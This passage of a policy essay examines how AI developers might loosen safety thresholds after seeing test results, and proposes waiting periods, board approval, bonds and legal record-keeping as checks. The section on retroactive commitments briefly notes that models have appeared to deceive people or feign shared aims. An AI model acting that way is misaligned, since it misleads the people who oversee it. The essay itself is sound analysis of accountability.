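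An executive who learns good news can still cancel a planned sale, because insider trading law punishes trades, not decisions to keep shares. But the SEC requires executives to act in good faith throughout the plan, so repeated convenient cancellations are risky. Cancellation is the main danger with an AI developer, because the company can get what it wants just by dropping a safeguard requirement. A developer that quietly withdraws a voluntary promise also loses only some of its reputation, while an executive who breaks the rules loses a legal defense and may face prosecution.

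### Which version applies, and from when

The closest equivalent of the SEC's approach would be to judge each model by the governing version of the developer's commitments, the one in force when the developer first knew the result, even if a newer version exists at release. This rule would have required OpenAI to assess o3 under its December 2023 framework, including the persuasion category it removed the day before releasing the model. Anthropic would have had to meet its older, stricter insider standard for Claude Opus 4 if it had informative evidence about the model before 14 May 2025.

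That proviso is hard to enforce, because a developer will want to count from the official test and outsiders can seldom show that it knew earlier. A developer might also retrain a model slightly after a bad score and call it a new model, so the rule has to cover every model built from the one tested.

Reinterpretation is harder to prevent, because a rule about versions can keep the old wording in force without settling what it means. For example, when Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.7, it rejected the literal reading of its old weapons threshold.

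The rule also gets complicated when versions change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, 134 days after version 3.0, and was the fifth version in that time. The August risk report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July. A model in that report would fall under version 3.3 if Anthropic first tested it in June, and under 3.1 or 3.2 if Anthropic first tested it in April.

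A waiting period avoids the need to know when the developer first saw a score. Stricter rules could take effect at once, but a weaker version would take effect only some time after publication. Let P be the day the developer publishes the weaker version, W the length of the wait, K the day it first has informative evidence about a model, and D the planned release date. If the developer publishes only after seeing the evidence, P is no earlier than K. Provided that W is longer than the time from K to D,

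P + W ≥ K + W > D

and the weaker version arrives too late for the planned release. Outsiders can check P and D without access to the company's files, though they need a rough idea of how long testing usually takes.

Suppose the invented company already had a public cut score of 60 and raised it to 70 on 3 March, after the informal trial of 12 February. It plans to release the model on 15 April, 62 days after the trial. With a 90-day wait, the new cut score applies from 1 June. The official score of 66 is above the old cut score, so the company must either add the safeguards or visibly delay the release by 47 days to avoid them.

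A 90-day wait is too short if staff tested the base model a year before release, as they may have. But a wait of a year or more would keep obviously bad thresholds in force for a long time. A developer could also always have a weaker version pending by publishing one every few months and withdrawing it if it wasn't needed for a model. The SEC's limits on overlapping plans address the same trick, and an AI rule could allow only one pending version and restart the waiting period after any withdrawal.

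Somebody also has to decide which changes weaken the commitments, since large revisions usually tighten some rules and loosen others. One workable test is whether the new version permits anything the old one forbade. If it does, that part has to wait, even if the developer has tightened other rules.

The waiting period must also apply to its own removal. Otherwise, a company could delete the waiting-period clause from its policy and change the threshold on the same day. Someone outside the company needs the power to enforce this rule.

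### Boards, contracts and bonds

An independent board could refuse to approve a late change, and even if it approved one, its minutes would record when and why the change was made. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, argues that neither a regulator who can withdraw a license nor a researcher who can resign in protest controls the decision to delay the next training run. It makes an exception for a board accountable to something other than the share price.

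Anthropic has given its board a limited role of this kind. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that, under version 3.0 of the company's policy, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission, must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed rests partly on how little the company's model adds to existing risks. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's prospectus that its founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

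Board members may also agree with management. Semafor reported that when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, a board member publicly defended the change and preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast". Directors who see the scores before they vote are under much the same pressure as the executives. A board would protect a threshold better if it approved the text before training and needed a large majority to weaken it later.

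An AI developer could promise a customer, an insurer or a government by contract that it will apply the version of its framework in force on a certain day, which gives the other party the right to object if it doesn't. But the two parties can agree to change the contract, and a customer who is waiting for the new model will readily waive the clause. The other party should therefore be one that would lose something if the developer weakened its safeguards, such as an insurer covering damage from the model.

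A developer could post a forfeitable bond, which it would lose if it broke the rule, much like the doctor's letter in Denver. The bond has to be large. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. If holding back a model for six weeks cost the company a tenth of its revenue over that period, it would lose nearly $800 million. If outsiders would detect a breach only half the time, the bond would have to exceed about $1.6 billion to make cheating unprofitable. Anthropic could afford that, since Mowshowitz says it has $131 billion in hand.

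A bond can also add to the pressure on a company to declare that its models lack dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky described such pressure inside Anthropic. If the company would also lose a billion dollars for releasing a model above the threshold, its staff would have another reason to find that the model was below it. It would be safer to attach the bond to facts that are easy to establish, such as whether the company changed the cut score during the waiting period. An independent custodian should decide whether the company broke the rule, and the money should go to someone with no influence over that decision.

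No major AI developer is publicly known to have posted such a bond for its thresholds.

### What the law requires

Laws on frontier AI have created several dated records, but they leave developers largely free to change their frameworks.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, their thresholds for catastrophic risk and how they will update the document. They must follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model.

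Thirty days is long enough for a developer to release a model before explaining the change that allowed it. If this law had applied to Anthropic's footnote of 14 May 2025, the company could have waited until 13 June to publish it, 22 days after releasing Claude Opus 4, though it published the footnote sooner. The required record is dated and gives reasons, but it comes after the change and doesn't have to state what test results the company had at the time.

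The law also requires a company to comply with its published framework, so rewriting the framework in June does not excuse a breach in May. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that knowingly lied about having set a threshold before a test would be taking a legal risk. Companies must also keep, for five years, the unredacted version of anything they redact, which preserves evidence for an investigation.

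The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic earns that in about eight minutes at its third-quarter rate, so the threat of publicity and a state investigation probably matters more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its final version largely follows California's law. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 was better suited to proving dates. It would have required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with records and dates of all revisions, for as long as a model was in use and five years afterwards. It would also have required them to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. An investigator with both sets of records could have compared the date a threshold changed with the date of a test.

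Illinois' SB 315 would require outside audits, which California does not. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed the framework in force at release would miss a threshold that changed the week before release. To catch such a change, the audit would have to cover earlier versions of the framework and the dates of the first tests.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most useful rules on dates. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Each time they update their safety framework, they must give it a version number and a date and explain how and why they changed it. They must also send the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework or an update. The office then has a dated copy that the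 developer cannot alter, including any parts that may not be made public. Signatories must keep their documentation for at least ten years.

The code also asks signatories to define measurable risk levels and to estimate when their models will pass those not yet reached. A dated estimate serves some of the same purposes as a public forecast.

None of these rules forbids a developer from weakening a threshold after seeing a test score. A developer must comply with the version in force but may replace it. The EU's regulator may object if the new version no longer controls the risks adequately, but the same objection would apply if the developer had written that version years earlier.

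It is also unclear which document the law covers. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties and writes that it will handle legal requirements beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy in other documents. Mowshowitz objects that the company has one submission for the law and another "for real". If the legal duties apply only to the compliance document, the company may be able to change a threshold in the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy without being legally required to explain the change.

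### The case for leaving room

A developer that writes a rule before seeing test results has less information for setting the threshold, so the stronger its proof that it knew nothing of the results, the less reason there is to expect a good threshold. Anthropic, for example, soon replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks in its 2023 policy. In version 3.4, Anthropic says it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that could never correct a badly chosen rule might spend heavily on the wrong safeguards or overlook a danger nobody had foreseen.

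Competition is a second reason for flexibility. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the original policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, of February 2026, removed this language. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research and influence the industry. It added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

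A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives rough numbers for this reasoning. If a company believes AI has about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the company moves quickly, but only 60 percent if somebody else gets there first, stopping alone looks like a bad choice. But any company that believes it is the most careful can make this calculation, and they can't all be right about that.

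Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's promise had always been conditional. The 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless rival was close to causing a catastrophe. The next version broadened this to any case in which a rival had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it might then lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act.

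Before the February rewrite, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and could lower it if rivals did not match it. After the rewrite, it started from a lower level and would adopt stronger measures if other companies did or if it had a clear lead. This leaves outsiders with less evidence, because Anthropic can now leave stronger security measures undone without announcing anything, whereas using the old exception would have required a dated step.

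Critics have replied to the competition argument in several ways. Williams and Freund fear that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because the promise made such releases more damaging to its reputation. A real pause could also have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, which a risk report cannot do. Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by then, and some may use the change as an excuse to weaken theirs. Williams and Freund add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

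They still came to view the rewrite moderately favorably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to keep a promise it would not honor. The rewrite kept all existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It also committed Anthropic to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and came at a similar cost.

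The timing of the rewrite is less reassuring. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. If so, Anthropic had a version of Mythos in the month it published the rewrite, and some of its staff had probably seen informative scores by 24 February. That makes version 3.0 a poor candidate for a commitment made before Mythos's test results, though it doesn't show that the scores influenced the policy.

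OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

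An exception like this can satisfy the timing condition, because OpenAI wrote it before the event that would trigger it. The trigger is also partly public, so outsiders could check that the rival's release came before the adjustment. But letting OpenAI judge for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable is dangerous. If every developer had the same clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, even if each company kept its safeguards slightly stricter than those of the last company to relax.

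The arguments for flexibility support modest promises, promises with stated exceptions, and revisions for future models, but they give much less support to changing the terms for a model the developer has already tested. A developer that worries about competitors can write the exception down in advance, as OpenAI did. If it finds a genuine mistake after a test, it can explain the mistake, disclose the score, and let an outside reviewer decide whether the correction should apply to that model. This would slow the developer somewhat but preserve most of the benefits of learning from experience.

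### Commitments written in hindsight

Some dangerous abilities may appear before anyone has set a threshold for them. One proposal is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which developers would act as though they had written a sensible commitment several years earlier. For instance, developers might have committed in 2020 to pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done such things, so under this proposal developers would now pause until safety researchers agreed on the right safeguards and developers put them in place.

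The proposal has some appeal as a check on gradually shifting standards. People who would have found a result alarming in 2020 may find it ordinary in 2026, simply because they have got used to such results. Asking what they would once have promised can remind them of their earlier judgment.

However, the proposal provides no evidence of an earlier promise, because anyone who now imagines a 2020 commitment already knows what models can do in 2026. A critic can choose conditions that models have met, just as a developer can choose a cut score that its model has missed. The proposal would also count near misses and ambiguous results as reasons to pause. This caution is defensible, but it gives whoever writes the commitment even more freedom to decide the outcome.

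Old documents would make a better standard. Anthropic's 2023 policy set a 50 percent threshold for autonomy, and archived copies preserve the exact wording. Anyone can apply that threshold to a current model and report the result. The company no longer promises to follow it, but set it without knowing the new scores.

A critic choosing among old documents can search through dozens of policies for the one that gives the desired verdict, which is the same problem as with the ten sealed thresholds. The critic should therefore state how they will choose before looking at the results, for example by taking each developer's first published framework. A developer that had no suitable rule should say openly that it is deciding after seeing the scores, and then fix a threshold for the next model.

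### The delays announced on 30 November 2026

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next training run shows that a costly decision need not follow from an earlier commitment. In his essay of 30 November, which StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay.

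The essay also described a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that the company had found its filters against misuse were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson describes the six-week delay as a delay of a release, but in the essay it applies to training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release pause, and reports that Anthropic is using the extra weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up better-protected computing systems.

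The training delay may well shrink Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The company's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock at the close as it was joining a set of global indexes.

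Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of training and would have spent those weeks refining the new models anyway. Someone else replied that a fake pause would be so egregious that an insider would expose it. The October prospectus is some further evidence that the pause was real, since a false statement there about the delay could bring legal liability.

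But even if the delay was real and cost billions, it doesn't show that Anthropic was following an earlier rule. A company could have delayed training until January whether it had set its security standard a year before or in October. By Amodei's account, Anthropic raised the standard recently and delayed the model because of it. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did, and no public rule required it to do more.

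The delay is evidence that Anthropic's leaders were willing to give up some of their lead for safety in the autumn of 2026. That is a reason to think better of them, but outsiders can't infer from it what the company will do when the next delay means giving up more. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, but he didn't say what would satisfy it.

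Anthropic's new rule is to wait 14 days before using a frontier model to help build more capable ones. This is closer to a prior commitment, because the company announced it before training the models it will cover. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt, that Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and that the essay does not provide for anyone to check or publish a log of how staff use the model during the wait. Amodei also calls the rule an experiment, so the company can still drop it.

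Anthropic could still use the training delay to make commitments whose timing outsiders can verify. Its next base model starts training in January, and nobody can test the model before then. If the company published the security and alignment standard it wants to reach and the thresholds for the finished model before training starts, or left them with a custodian, the text would predate any evidence from the model. A rule that weaker versions can't take effect until after the model's release would then keep the company from loosening the standard or thresholds once the scores came in.
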